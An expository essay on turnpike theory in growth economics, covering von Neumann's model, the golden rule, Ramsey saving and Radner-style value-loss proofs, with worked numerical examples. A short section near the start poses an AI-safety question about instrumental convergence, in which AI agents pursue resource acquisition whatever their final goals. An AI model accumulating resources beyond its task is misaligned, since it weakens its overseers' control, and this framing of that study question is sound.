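# Golden-rule and modified-golden-rule turnpikes: how valuing consumption along the way changes what an agent accumulates

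## Stocks, consumption and planning horizons

Turnpike theory, a part of mathematical economics and of control theory (the study of how best to steer a system that changes over time), describes the shape of the best plans over long periods. An agent that produces things, such as an economy or a firm, must repeatedly choose between consuming its output and adding it to the stock it produces with. In a wide class of such problems, the best plan over a long enough period stays close to a single path, called the turnpike, for most of that time, wherever the agent starts and whatever it must hold at the end.

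The turnpike depends on what the planner values. A planner who cares only about the final stock heads for the path of fastest growth. One who also values consumption along the way heads for the golden rule if they weigh later and earlier consumption equally, or for the modified golden rule, which has a smaller stock, if they give later consumption less weight.

### Stocks, flows and the fixed factor

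A stock is a quantity that an agent holds at a moment, and a flow is a quantity per period. The machines in a factory are a stock, and the goods that leave it each week are a flow. The agent uses its stock, k, to produce output. Consumption, c, is the flow of output that the agent uses up for whatever it values instead of adding to the stock.

Most production also needs a fixed factor, an input such as labour or land that the agent cannot increase along with its stock. A farmer with ten hectares gains a lot from a first tractor, less from a second and almost nothing from a ninth. Under the law of diminishing returns, each further unit of one input adds less output than the last when another input is fixed.

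The accumulation equation puts these pieces together. Let K be the whole stock and L the amount of labour, and let output be F(K, L), where doubling both inputs doubles output. The stock gains whatever output the agent does not consume, and it loses a fraction δ each period to wear, which economists call depreciation:

dK/dt = F(K, L) − δK − C

Now divide by L, so that k = K/L is the stock per worker, c = C/L is consumption per worker and f(k) = F(k, 1) is output per worker. If the number of workers grows at rate n, the same stock has to stretch over more people each period, and k shrinks by nk on that account. The result is

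dk/dt = f(k) − (n + δ)k − c

The stock per worker grows by output per worker minus consumption and minus the investment needed to replace worn equipment and equip new workers. Steady technical progress at a rate g subtracts a further gk if k measures the stock per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's rising skill.

One numerical case will serve throughout. Output is k^(1/3), so that a stock 1% larger yields about a third of 1% more output. Depreciation is δ = 0.05 a period, and neither population nor technology grows (n = g = 0). The equation becomes

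dk/dt = k^(1/3) − 0.05k − c

An agent that holds a stock of 8 produces 2 units a period and loses 0.4 to wear. If it consumes 1 unit, its stock grows by 0.6 a period; if it consumes 1.6, its stock stays at 8 for as long as it likes. A state of this sort, in which the stock does not change, is a steady state. There is one for every stock from zero up to about 89.4, and each has its own level of consumption:

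| Stock k | Output k^(1/3) | Lost to wear, 0.05k | Consumption that keeps the stock constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 27 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 89.4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0 |

The first two columns show diminishing returns. The second unit of output takes 7 more units of stock, the third 19 and the fourth 37. Wear, however, rises in proportion to the stock. The consumption an agent can sustain forever therefore rises at first, peaks at a stock somewhere between 8 and 64, and falls to zero at a stock of 89.4, where repairs use up all output. The stock at the peak is the golden-rule stock.

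When the workforce grows at the rate n, a constant k means that the total stock K also grows at the rate n. This is a simple case of balanced growth, in which all stocks grow at the same rate and so keep their proportions. The idea is more informative in an economy with many goods, because some mixtures of steel, grain and machines can grow faster than others.

### Two objectives

A plan needs a planning horizon, the length of time T it covers, and an objective, the quantity to be maximized. The two objectives here apply to the same equation and differ only in what they include.

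| | Terminal-stock objective | Flow-utility objective |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | k(T) | ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt |
| Subject to | the accumulation equation, k(0) = k₀, c ≥ 0 | the accumulation equation, k(0) = k₀, c ≥ 0, k(T) ≥ k_T |
| What consumption at time t adds | nothing | e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) |
| What stock left at time T adds | everything | nothing beyond meeting the requirement k_T |

Under the terminal-stock objective, consumption only reduces the final stock. When there are several stocks, the planner first chooses the proportions wanted at the end and then maximises the number of bundles in those proportions.

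The flow-utility objective adds up the utility u of consumption at every moment of the horizon and has two parameters. The discount rate ρ sets how fast the weight on utility falls with time. At ρ = 0.02, utility 50 periods away counts for about 37% as much as the same utility today, and at ρ = 0 all moments count equally. The curvature θ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The usual form is u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or log c when θ = 1, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth c^(−θ). At θ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. At θ = 0, utility is linear, so the next unit is always worth the same.

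HET Website's *Optimal Growth* sets out the same finite-horizon problem but leaves out depreciation. It also discounts at ρ − n, because its planner multiplies each worker's utility by a growing number of workers. The two ways of discounting agree when there is no population growth.

An objective can combine flow utility with a value on the terminal stock. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, write the general problem as a running term, summed over the horizon, plus a terminal term that depends only on the final state. A terminal-stock objective has no running term, and a flow-utility objective has no terminal term, though the problem may include a required final stock.

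### What a turnpike is

The name "turnpike" comes from an American word for a toll motorway. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced it in 1958, and *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the passage. In their analogy, a fast road runs beside a network of minor roads. The minor roads may be quicker between two nearby towns, but a driver going far enough does best to get on to the turnpike, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end". Samuelson (1970) explained the idea to his Nobel audience with a drive from Boston to Los Angeles, then stated it mathematically as a "triple limit": as the horizon grows, the fraction of time the traveller spends within any given distance of the road, however small, approaches one.

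In the modern definition, a problem has a turnpike k̄ if for every distance ε > 0 there is a number ν(ε) such that, for every horizon T and every starting stock in the range under study, the best plan spends at most ν(ε) periods further than ε from k̄. The bound ν(ε) does not depend on T. If it were 40 periods for some ε, a plan could spend up to 40% of its time away from the turnpike over 100 periods, but at most 4% over 1,000 and 0.4% over 10,000. Samuelson's triple limit is a weaker condition. It would allow the time away to grow like the square root of the horizon, 10 periods out of 100 and 100 out of 10,000, in which case the fraction would still shrink to zero but no fixed bound would hold.

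Small computed examples illustrate the bound. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) plots the best plans for two one-dimensional problems at horizons of 5, 7 and so on up to 19 periods. In one of them, leftover money has no value to the agent, so every plan ends with none. As the horizon lengthens, the number of periods away from the turnpike stays the same, and the extra periods are all added in the middle. Faulwasser and Grüne also vary the starting point, using a fishery whose highest sustainable fish density is 5. From starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and with slightly different horizons, the best harvesting plans all move to a density of 2.75, hold it there, and fish it down at the end.

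The definition limits the total time a plan spends away from the turnpike but not when that time falls, so a plan could in principle leave the turnpike midway and come back. It also requires the same turnpike for every starting point in the range. A path that attracts only plans that start near it is a local turnpike, which *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015) allows for.

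In many problems a stronger statement holds, the exponential turnpike property:

|k(t) − k̄| ≤ C (e^(−γt) + e^(−γ(T−t)))

Here C and γ are positive constants that do not depend on T. The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades as time passes, and the second is the effect of the end point, which is negligible until the end is near. The fixed bound follows from this. If the distance exceeds ε, at least one of the two exponentials must exceed ε/2C, which can happen only within (1/γ) ln(2C/ε) periods of the start or the end. The time away is therefore at most twice that length. Trélat and Zuazua prove the exponential property for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, whatever the two end points. Growth models are nonlinear, and for nonlinear problems their result is local. Samuelson compared the shape of the best plan to a rope between two nails, which sags towards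 the ground as the plan bends towards the turnpike.

Economists have used the one word for three different results. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the distinction to McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*:

- An early turnpike concerns finite plans that start from the same stocks but must end with different ones. They run close together in their opening periods.
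- A middle turnpike concerns finite plans that may differ at both ends. They run close together in between.
- A late turnpike concerns plans with no end date. They draw together in the distant future, whatever stocks they start from.

Samuelson's turnpike is the middle turnpike. By the 1980s, as Khan and Piazza describe, McKenzie was using "turnpike result" for convergence in the distant future, the late turnpike, and readers of the economics literature today will often find only that sense. The difference matters for an agent with a finite horizon, because a late-turnpike theorem has no last day and so can't describe how the agent behaves as that day approaches. From here on, "turnpike" without an adjective means the middle turnpike.

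### How the theory came about

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. His answer was a path of capital that climbs towards the stock giving the highest utility the nation can sustain. John von Neumann's 1937 model had many goods but did not value consumption for its own sake. It treated labour as a product made from what workers eat, and he looked for the fastest balanced growth. *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (Chu, 2021) describes how the 1945 English version of von Neumann's article led Samuelson to his first turnpike paper, a RAND Corporation memorandum dated 29 June 1949. Samuelson spent part of the 1950s on what he later called a "fruitless" search for a proof, and the idea reached a wider public in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, the 1958 book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow.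 In all this work after von Neumann, the plan aimed at final stocks. In the 1960s, economists returned to valuing consumption along the way, as Ramsey had. According to Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, Tjalling Koopmans presented his version at a Vatican study week in October 1963. He and David Cass both published in 1965. *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (Cass, 1966) then proved a turnpike theorem for finite plans that count consumption, with the modified golden rule as the turnpike. Hiroshi Atsumi (1965), David Gale (1967) and McKenzie (1968) extended the theory with consumption to economies with several goods.

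### The question about AI agents

The same distinction bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. A stock is a resource in this sense. One objective counts only the stock the agent holds at the end, while the other gives the agent a reason to use it up along the way. Would an AI agent rewarded continuously for what it does with its resources accumulate less than one judged only at the end of its task?

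## Objectives that count only the final stock

An agent that values only its final stock has no reason to consume anything, so its only problem is how to grow. If it holds several goods, its growth rate depends on their proportions. Over a long horizon, the best proportions are those given by John von Neumann's model of an expanding economy. He built it without a planner in mind, to determine which production methods such an economy would use and at what prices.

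### Von Neumann's model

Von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy that makes goods out of one another. It has a list of production methods, which economists now call activities, and each takes one period. The input matrix A lists how much of each good each activity uses up at the start of the period when run at unit level, and the output matrix B lists how much it yields at the end. If the agent runs the activities at levels x, it needs the inputs Ax and ends the period with Bx, and doubling every level doubles both.

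The set-up allows more activities than goods, and one activity may yield several goods at once. Von Neumann used the possibility of several outputs to account for wear. A new loom and a one-year-old loom count as different goods, so weaving turns yarn and a new loom into cloth and a one-year-old loom.

In von Neumann's model, consumption serves only to maintain workers, so their food is an input to production, like seed or fuel. He assumed that "all income in excess of necessities of life will be reinvested". He also assumed that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, so the economy has no fixed factor and diminishing returns never slow its growth.

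He then looked for balanced growth, in which every activity level rises by the same factor α each period. That is possible only if each period's output covers the next period's inputs:

αAx ≤ Bx

A factor of 1.05 means growth of 5% a period. The same economy has prices p, one for each good, and an interest factor, which is one plus the interest rate. In equilibrium no activity can make a profit after interest. If the interest factor equals α, that condition is

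pB ≤ αpA

The left side is the value of what each activity produces, and the right side is the cost of its inputs plus interest. In addition, a good that the economy produces in excess has a price of zero, and nobody runs an activity that makes a loss.

Von Neumann proved that activity levels and prices of this kind always exist. His proof extended Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and he noted its connection to his earlier work on game theory. He also proved that the interest factor must equal the expansion factor, and that this number is unique even when several sets of levels or prices satisfy the conditions. It is both the largest factor by which the whole economy can expand and the lowest interest factor at which some set of prices leaves no activity with a profit. Uniqueness depends on the assumption that every activity uses or makes some of every good, since otherwise the economy could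 split into unconnected parts that grow at different rates. The expansion factor α can be 1 or less. If the activities cannot replace what they use up, the economy shrinks even on the best balanced path.

The stock proportions that go with the largest α define the von Neumann ray. It is called a ray because, on a graph with one axis for each good, an economy in balanced growth at this rate moves outwards along a straight line from the origin.

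### An economy of grain and tools

Suppose that an agent makes grain and tools, with one activity for each:

| To make | Grain used | Tools used |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of grain | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One unit of tools | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The grain it uses includes seed and the workers' food. Tools wear out in one period, and the agent cannot store grain or tools, so it loses whatever it leaves idle.

Making one unit of each good uses 0.9 units of each, so equal stocks of grain and tools can grow by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%, every period. No other mixture grows as fast for long. Each unit of either good takes 0.9 units of inputs in total, so the combined stock of grain and tools cannot grow by more than 11% a period. The von Neumann ray is therefore 1:1, with growth factor α = 1/0.9. Equal prices support this ray. If each good is priced at 1, the inputs to a unit of either good cost 0.9, interest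 raises the cost to 1, and the output sells for 1.

Other proportions do much worse. An agent that made four units of grain for every five of tools would use up all the grain it made and could not grow. One that made one unit of grain for every three of tools would need 1.7 units of grain for every unit it produced, so its stocks would shrink by 41% a period.

Suppose the agent now has a terminal-stock objective. It starts with 4 units of grain and 1 of tools, and it wants to finish ten periods later with as many bundles as possible of one unit of grain and three of tools. Neither its starting mix nor its target mix is on the ray.

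We can find the best plan by working backwards. To finish with s bundles, the agent must begin the last period with 1.7s units of grain and 1.9s of tools. To have those, it must begin the period before with 1.61s and 1.63s, and the one before that with 1.457s and 1.459s. The two amounts converge quickly, and ten periods before the end they agree to nine decimal places, at about 0.697s each. The agent starts with only one unit of tools, so s is at most 1/0.697, or about 1.43.

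| End of period | Grain | Tools | Tools per unit of grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as given | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0, after discarding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 2.34 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 2.44 | 2.72 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.30 | 3.00 |

The agent immediately throws away three of its four units of grain because tools are the bottleneck. It could instead use its single unit of tools to make 2.5 units of grain, but it would then have no tools and could never produce again. After discarding the grain, it keeps equal stocks of both goods, although it wants three times as many tools as grain, and turns towards its target only in the last two periods. Had it stayed on this equal-stock ray to the end, it would have finished with 2.87 units of each good, enough for only 0.96 bundles.

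With a horizon of 100 periods, the last three rows would show the same proportions, and the extra 90 periods would be added in the middle. With a horizon of one period, which corresponds to the drive between two nearby towns in the turnpike analogy, the agent would go straight from (4, 1) to about 0.53 units of grain and 1.58 of tools without touching the ray.

### From an example to a theorem

Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow stated the general result in their 1958 book. For an agent that wants the largest possible final stock in given proportions, the von Neumann ray is a turnpike in the sense of Samuelson's triple limit. Their proof had a gap, and it covered only two-sector economies and paths already near the ray. McKenzie gave a rigorous proof for any number of sectors in 1963.

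A shorter proof with a stronger conclusion was already available. Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, proved that the best plan spends at most a fixed number of periods away from the ray, however long the horizon. The proof compares the plan with a simple alternative, using the turnpike prices p to measure how far the plan falls behind, and needs little more than multiplication.

Here k₀ is the list of starting stocks, k_T is the list of final stocks, and W(k) is the number of complete target bundles in a stock k. In the example, a stock of 2 grain and 3 tools contains one bundle.

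Begin with the alternative, or comparison path. If the agent starts with some of every good, it can discard stock until what remains, k*, lies exactly on the ray. It can then grow by the factor α in every period and finish with αᵀk*. Since W counts bundles, multiplying the stock by αᵀ multiplies the number of bundles by αᵀ too. The best plan must do at least as well, so

αᵀ W(k*) ≤ W(k_T)

At turnpike prices no activity makes a profit, so the value of the agent's stock can grow by a factor of at most α in any period, whatever the plan. Only activities that break even reach that limit. If the ray's mixture of activities is the only one that breaks even, any other mixture grows in value by a factor of less than α. Radner's value-loss lemma shows that for every distance ε > 0 there is a number λ < 1 such that a plan more than ε from the ray grows in value by a factor of at most λα in that period.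 Every mixture at least ε from the ray falls short of α, and because these mixtures form a closed and bounded set, the smallest shortfall is more than zero.

So if the best plan spends τ periods away from the ray, the value of its final stock satisfies

pk_T ≤ λ^τ αᵀ pk₀

It remains to connect value with bundles. Only relative prices matter, so one can scale all the prices up until a stock's value is never smaller than the number of bundles it contains. The inequalities then join into a chain:

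αᵀ W(k*) ≤ W(k_T) ≤ pk_T ≤ λ^τ αᵀ pk₀

The factor αᵀ stands at both ends and cancels, and the horizon goes with it. What is left is W(k*) ≤ λ^τ pk₀, or

τ ≤ ln(pk₀ / W(k*)) / ln(1/λ)

The right-hand side depends on the starting stocks, the target, the technology and the choice of ε. If pk₀ is five times W(k*) and each period off the ray loses 5% of the stock's value, τ cannot exceed 31. Each loss leaves the agent with less stock to grow from, so a plan that leaves the ray too often ends up behind one that simply discards its surplus and grows along the ray.

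The theorem fixes the proportions of the stocks but not their size. In the common example the turnpike is one particular quantity of stock, but here the stock grows without limit along the ray. Koopmans's *Economic Growth at a Maximal Rate* (1964) presents the argument geometrically for two commodities, with a numerical example and a variant of Radner's theorem.

### Where the proof can fail

The article's later printing, Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, singles out two conditions as the most restrictive.

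One condition is that the agent's preferences over final stocks be homogeneous, so that scaling up every stock scales up their value to the agent in a regular way. Counting bundles meets this condition. Without homogeneity, αᵀ would not cancel. For example, an agent that wants 100 units of grain and has no use for more could, over a long enough horizon, reach 100 by many routes, most of them slow, and would lose nothing by staying away from the ray.

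The other condition is that the ray be the only direction of growth that breaks even at turnpike prices. The grain-and-tools economy fails it. At equal prices both activities break even, so every mixture of them does, and an agent that uses all its stock loses no value in a period spent off the ray. In the last row of the table, the final stocks of 1.43 and 4.30 add up to 5.74, the same total the agent would have held had it stayed on the ray. Radner's lemma relies on a loss in each period spent off the ray, so it cannot be applied here one period at a time.

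The plan still keeps to the ray because imbalances grow. If the agent uses up all its stock, the gap between its tools and its grain multiplies by ten each period while the total grows by only 11%, so the gap grows ninefold as a share of the total. A gap of 1% becomes 9% and then 81%. Once the gap passes about 11%, no combination of the two activities can use up both goods, so the agent has to leave some of its stock idle and loses value. Only an imbalance that appears just before the end avoids this loss, so the plan turns towards 1:3 in the last two periods.

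McKenzie studied such economies in general. He took the whole set of mixtures that break even, now known as the von Neumann facet, and asked whether a path that stays on it for ever must approach the ray. Where it must, a turnpike theorem still holds, but the general guarantee for these economies is weaker than Radner's. It limits the time off the ray to a small fraction of the horizon, not to a fixed number of periods. The grain-and-tools plan does better than this, because however long the horizon, its proportions are more than 5% off the ray at only three dates, the start and the last two.

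Both results also assume that technology stays fixed. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) found that even when production possibilities change over time, the prices associated with long efficient paths still converge under fairly mild conditions on the technology. A planner in a changing economy may therefore still have a turnpike to follow, though the proportions of goods along it may vary over time.

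### One good and a fixed factor

With a single good there are no proportions to choose, and a terminal-stock objective has a very plain solution: save everything and consume nothing. With c = 0, the accumulation equation of the common example becomes

dk/dt = k^(1/3) − 0.05k

Unlike von Neumann's economy, this one has a fixed factor, so growth slows down and stops at the largest sustainable stock, 89.4. The equation has an exact solution. Write z for k^(2/3), and it turns into dz/dt = (2/3)(1 − 0.05z), which gives

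z(t) = 20 − (20 − z(0)) e^(−t/30)

The limit z = 20 corresponds to k = 20^(3/2) = 89.4. An agent that starts with a stock of 1 and saves everything ends with these amounts:

| Horizon T | Final stock |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 32.8 |
| 50 | 66.5 |
| 100 | 84.9 |
| 200 | 89.3 |

The stock comes within 1% of 89.4 after about 149 periods and stays there. An agent with 1,000 periods takes the same 149 periods to get that close, so 89.4 is a turnpike in the full sense. The plan doesn't leave the turnpike near the end, because the agent wants to finish with that stock.

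At a stock of 66.5, one more unit adds about 0.02 to output each period and 0.05 to wear, so it leaves the agent with less output after replacing wear in every later period. An agent that valued its consumption would have stopped well before this. An agent with a terminal-stock objective keeps accumulating because it has no other use for the output it gives up.

Von Neumann's treatment of consumption as upkeep is easy to apply here. If the agent's workers must eat 0.8 units a period for production to continue, the stock stops growing when output less wear equals 0.8, at a stock of 64. Upkeep lowers this ceiling just as a higher rate of wear would. The agent still consumes no more than it must and puts everything else into the stock.

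### Does anyone want only a final stock?

Many agents care about what they have at the end, but nearly all of them also care about the time before it. A household that maximised only its wealth on the last day would live at subsistence until then. A government that did the same would keep a whole generation poor to leave behind factories whose use its objective does not value.

Morishima (1960), in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*, brought consumption explicitly into von Neumann's model, let it respond to prices, the interest rate and the real wage, and showed that balanced growth was still possible. But this gave a planner no reason to value consumption. The return to Ramsey's approach in the 1960s did, and Khan and Piazza describe that return as a step out of a framework that was narrow from an economic point of view. Koopmans, who wrote one of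 the clearest expositions of the turnpike, later described von Neumann's paper as "not very good economics". Some historians of economic thought reject that verdict because they think it holds von Neumann to the standards of neoclassical economics, of which he was critical, and overlooks an older classical tradition.

The theorem can be defended as a description of efficient accumulation, whatever the accumulation is for. A plan is efficient if no other plan from the same start ends with more of one good and no less of any other. Someone who wants to win a war, endow a university or eat well in old age has reason to avoid waste, and a plan that spends longer than necessary away from the ray wastes growth. Keeler's paper is about efficient paths in this sense, with no mention of a planner who values capital for its own sake. The argument also applies to part of a longer life. An agent that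 means to consume nothing beyond upkeep for the next thirty periods should treat those periods as a problem of final stocks, whatever it wants afterwards. The same path suits an agent that wants to reach a fixed target as soon as possible. The theorem has had at least one practical use of this kind, when Jinkichi Tsukui fitted it to input–output data for Japan and the government used the resulting model in its planning.

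I find this defence convincing for the question of proportions and much weaker for the question of how much to save.

The final-stock turnpike tells an agent which goods to accumulate along the way, which is useful to any agent with several goods and a distant purpose. But an agent that consumes steadily takes goods out in every period, and the fastest-growing mixture may contain little of what it likes to consume. With a single good, the advice doesn't help because there are no proportions to choose. The only choice is how much to save, and an agent that values consumption along the way will not save everything throughout its horizon.

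## Counting consumption without discounting: the golden rule

Unlike the final-stock planner, an agent that adds up its utility from consumption, weighting every period equally, has a reason to consume output along the way. It wants a stock large enough to produce well, but not so large that upkeep takes most of the output. Over a long horizon, it spends nearly all its time close to the stock that supports the most consumption.

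### The stock that supports the most consumption

To keep its stock per worker at k, an agent must invest (n + δ)k each period. It can consume the rest of its output:

m(k) = f(k) − (n + δ)k

One more unit of stock raises output by f′(k), the slope of the production function, and raises upkeep by n + δ. As long as the extra output is larger, a bigger stock allows more consumption. Diminishing returns shrink the extra output until the two are equal, and m(k) peaks there, at the golden-rule stock k̄:

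f′(k̄) = n + δ

In the common example, another unit of stock always adds 0.05 to wear. At a stock of 8 it adds 0.083 to output, so it is worth having, but at 27 it adds only 0.037, which is less than the added wear. The two are equal when 1/(3k^(2/3)) = 0.05, which gives k̄ = (20/3)^(3/2), or about 17.2. The agent then produces 2.58 units a period, uses 0.86 to replace wear and consumes c̄ = 1.72. An agent that values only its final stock approaches 89.4, so counting consumption cuts the stock to about a fifth of that.

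With 5 units of capital more than the golden-rule stock, the agent can still consume about 1.70 a period forever, and with 5 units less, about 1.69. Both are within 2% of the maximum. Population growth can move the golden-rule stock by more than 5 units. If the number of workers grew by 2% a period, new workers would need equipment, and the golden-rule stock would fall to 10.4 per worker, with consumption of 1.45.

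The condition does not involve utility, so an agent that strongly dislikes uneven consumption has the same k̄ as one that doesn't mind it, provided both prefer more consumption to less. In the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of the 1963 Vatican meeting, one contributor concluded that the interest rate on the undiscounted optimum equals the economy's natural growth rate, whatever consumers' utility functions are. In the notation here, the interest rate is f′(k) − δ, the return on a unit of stock after wear, and the condition sets it equal to n. Interest also equaled growth in von Neumann's economy, but for a different reason, because nobody in it consumed more than upkeep.

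A peak need not exist. *Golden Rule in Growth Models*, an encyclopedia article, lists sufficient conditions that the economist Edmund Phelps gave in 1965: labour grows at a constant rate, depreciation is constant, any technical progress acts by making labour more productive, at a constant rate, and production is impossible without labour. The last condition is why m(k) eventually falls. If output is zero without labour, output per unit of stock falls towards zero as the stock per worker rises, so upkeep eventually exceeds output.

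### The name and the moral rule

*The golden rule of accumulation* (Phelps 1961) gave the condition its name. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, credited six authors with solving the problem independently within a few years: Maurice Allais, Jacques Desrousseaux, Phelps, Joan Robinson, Trevor Swan and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. By Allais's account, Desrousseaux was first, in an unpublished paper of 1959. Robinson called her version a "neo-classical theorem".

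Phelps named the golden rule after the precept "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". If every generation must save the same share of its output, any one generation would want the earlier ones to have saved the share that gives it the most to consume, which is a third in the common example. Phelps's rule is that each generation should save that share too.

The resemblance to the moral rule ends there. The moral rule tells a person how to treat others, whatever their starting point, while the economic rule compares economies that already have their stocks and finds the one with the highest consumption. An economy that starts with a stock of 8 would have to consume less than the 1.6 it could sustain, perhaps for decades, so that later generations could have 1.72. Its first generation would receive nothing in return. Whether that generation ought to make the sacrifice depends on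 how one weighs its loss against the later generations' gain, which the condition f′(k̄) = n + δ does not determine. The Nobel Prize committee (2006), which awarded Phelps the prize, described his result more carefully, as a rule of thumb for long-run saving that follows from a requirement to treat future generations equally.

### Bliss, and sums that never end

The undiscounted objective works over a finite horizon because it is a finite sum, but it usually fails without an end date. With log utility, an agent that consumes 1.6 per period forever gains 0.47 per period, and one that consumes 1.72 gains 0.54. Both totals are infinite, so the objective cannot rank the second plan above the first. A different formula cannot fully fix this. Koopmans, partly with Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson, showed that no utility function over all consumption paths treats every date alike and also meets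 the other reasonable requirements that economists had placed on such functions.

Ramsey had found a way around this in 1928. He measured how far each plan fell short of a state he called bliss, which is reached when consumers have all they could want or when more stock would add nothing to net output, whichever comes first. In the common example, consumers never have enough and another unit of stock stops adding to net output at a stock of 17.2, so bliss is the golden-rule state.

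With a growing population, raising stock per worker above the golden-rule level can still add to net output, but not enough to equip new workers at the higher level. Koopmans therefore substituted the golden-rule path for bliss, which he thought a "lesser strain on the imagination". He counted utility per worker and gave no extra weight to larger generations, so an extra unit of consumption per worker counts the same in any decade. A critic could object that each person in a larger generation then counts for less, though weighting generations by size makes no difference when population growth is zero (n = 0).

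The agent compares paths by the total of u(c) − u(c̄), the gain or shortfall against golden-rule utility. Koopmans proved that this total has an upper bound that holds for every feasible path at every horizon. An agent can beat the golden rule for a while by running down its stock, but not indefinitely. A path's total either converges to a finite number or falls without limit. Only paths with a finite total can be optimal, and among these the agent looks for the highest.

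This comparison also gives a rule for saving. An agent climbing from a stock of 8 to 17.2 passes every level in between. At each one it lags behind bliss by u(c̄) − u(c) a period, and it needs 1/(m(k) − c) periods to add the next unit. That unit therefore costs

(u(c̄) − u(c)) / (m(k) − c)

in lost utility. Consuming more reduces the lag but prolongs it. The cost is lowest when

u′(c) × (m(k) − c) = u(c̄) − u(c)

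which is Ramsey's rule: the rate at which the stock grows, multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption, equals the distance from bliss. With log utility and a stock of 8, the agent produces 2 units, consumes about 1.12, replaces wear of 0.40 and adds 0.48 to its stock.

### Ranking plans by overtaking

Von Weizsäcker and Atsumi, in the same journal issue in 1965, proposed a way to compare plans that needs no infinite sum and no state of bliss. One plan overtakes another, and ranks above it, if its total utility over the first T periods is higher for every T beyond some date. A plan is optimal if it does at least as well, in this sense, as every other plan from the same start.

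Two agents with log utility each start with a stock of 8. The first keeps its stock at 8 and consumes 1.6 a period forever. The second consumes 1.2 a period until its stock reaches 17.2, which takes about 19 periods, and 1.72 a period after that. During those 19 periods, the second agent gets 0.29 less utility a period than the first, a total loss of about 5.5. It then gets 0.073 more a period, so its total utility catches up about 94 periods from the start, and its lead then grows without limit. An agent with a horizon of only 50 periods and no required final stock would do better with the first plan.

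The two versions of the criterion treat ties differently. Suppose one plan yields utility of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another yields 0, 1, 0, 1. The first plan's running total is ahead by 1 after every odd period, and the totals are equal after every even one. Atsumi required an optimal plan's total to stay strictly ahead from some period on, which leaves this pair unranked. Von Weizsäcker required only that the total not fall behind from some period on, so his version ranks the first plan at least as high as the second. Neither version can rank two plans if the lead keeps switching between them.

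An infinite-horizon plan may still help an agent whose time is limited. Khan and Piazza recount that Gale defended the infinite horizon by comparing it to guiding a ship on a long journey. The purpose is to decide what to do now, and the distant future matters only because it affects that choice.

### The value-loss proof with consumption

The turnpike theorem for finite plans does not require a criterion for comparing infinite plans. Atsumi proved it for an economy with two goods, and Gale and McKenzie proved it for any number of goods. The proof follows the same steps as Radner's for final stocks, with one change to each step. The single-good case shows all of these changes.

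Start with the price of stock. At the golden rule, an extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c̄), and the agent can turn a unit of stock into a unit of consumption, so let p̄ = u′(c̄) be the price of both. With log utility it is 1/1.72, or 0.58. Now credit the agent in each period with its utility plus the value of whatever it adds to its stock. That credit can never exceed golden-rule utility:

u(c) + p̄ dk/dt ≤ u(c̄)

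Two facts give the inequality. Because each extra unit of consumption is worth no more than the last, u(c) is at most u(c̄) + p̄(c − c̄). And because c + dk/dt = m(k), consumption and additions to the stock cannot together exceed c̄, the peak of m. The amount by which the agent falls short is the value loss:

value loss = [u(c̄) + p̄(c − c̄) − u(c)] + p̄[c̄ − m(k)]

The first bracket is the loss from consuming unevenly, and the second is the loss from holding a stock other than k̄. Neither can be negative. For every distance ε > 0, there is a positive number ℓ such that holding a stock more than ε from k̄ causes a loss of at least ℓ per period. With log utility and ε = 5, ℓ is about 0.012.

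Adding up over the horizon, the stock terms collapse into the difference between the first and the last stock. If the best plan spends τ periods more than ε from k̄ and ends with at least the required k_T, then

total utility ≤ T u(c̄) + p̄(k₀ − k_T) − τℓ

For the comparison path, the agent moves from k₀ to k̄ in a fixed number of periods, stays there, and leaves just in time to finish with k_T. Its total falls short of T u(c̄) only by D, the cost of the opening and closing stretches, and D does not depend on T. The best plan does at least as well, so T u(c̄) − D is no more than the ceiling above. The term T u(c̄) appears on both sides and cancels:

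τ ≤ (D + p̄(k₀ − k_T)) / ℓ

Suppose the agent must start and finish with a stock of 8. It can consume 1.2 for 19 periods to reach 17.2, stay there, and consume 2.2 for the last 18 periods to come back down. The climb loses 6.9 units of utility and the descent regains 4.4, so D is about 2.5. The bound is then about 200 periods, whether the horizon is 500 periods or 50,000. The best plan spends only about 19 periods that far from the golden rule. The bound is loose because the loss at a stock of 8 is almost six times the minimum loss ℓ, and because the bound ignores the utility lost to uneven consumption.

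The steps match as follows:

| Step | Only the final stock counts | Consumption counts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison path | Discard stock to reach the ray, then grow along it | Move to k̄, stay, leave in time for k_T |
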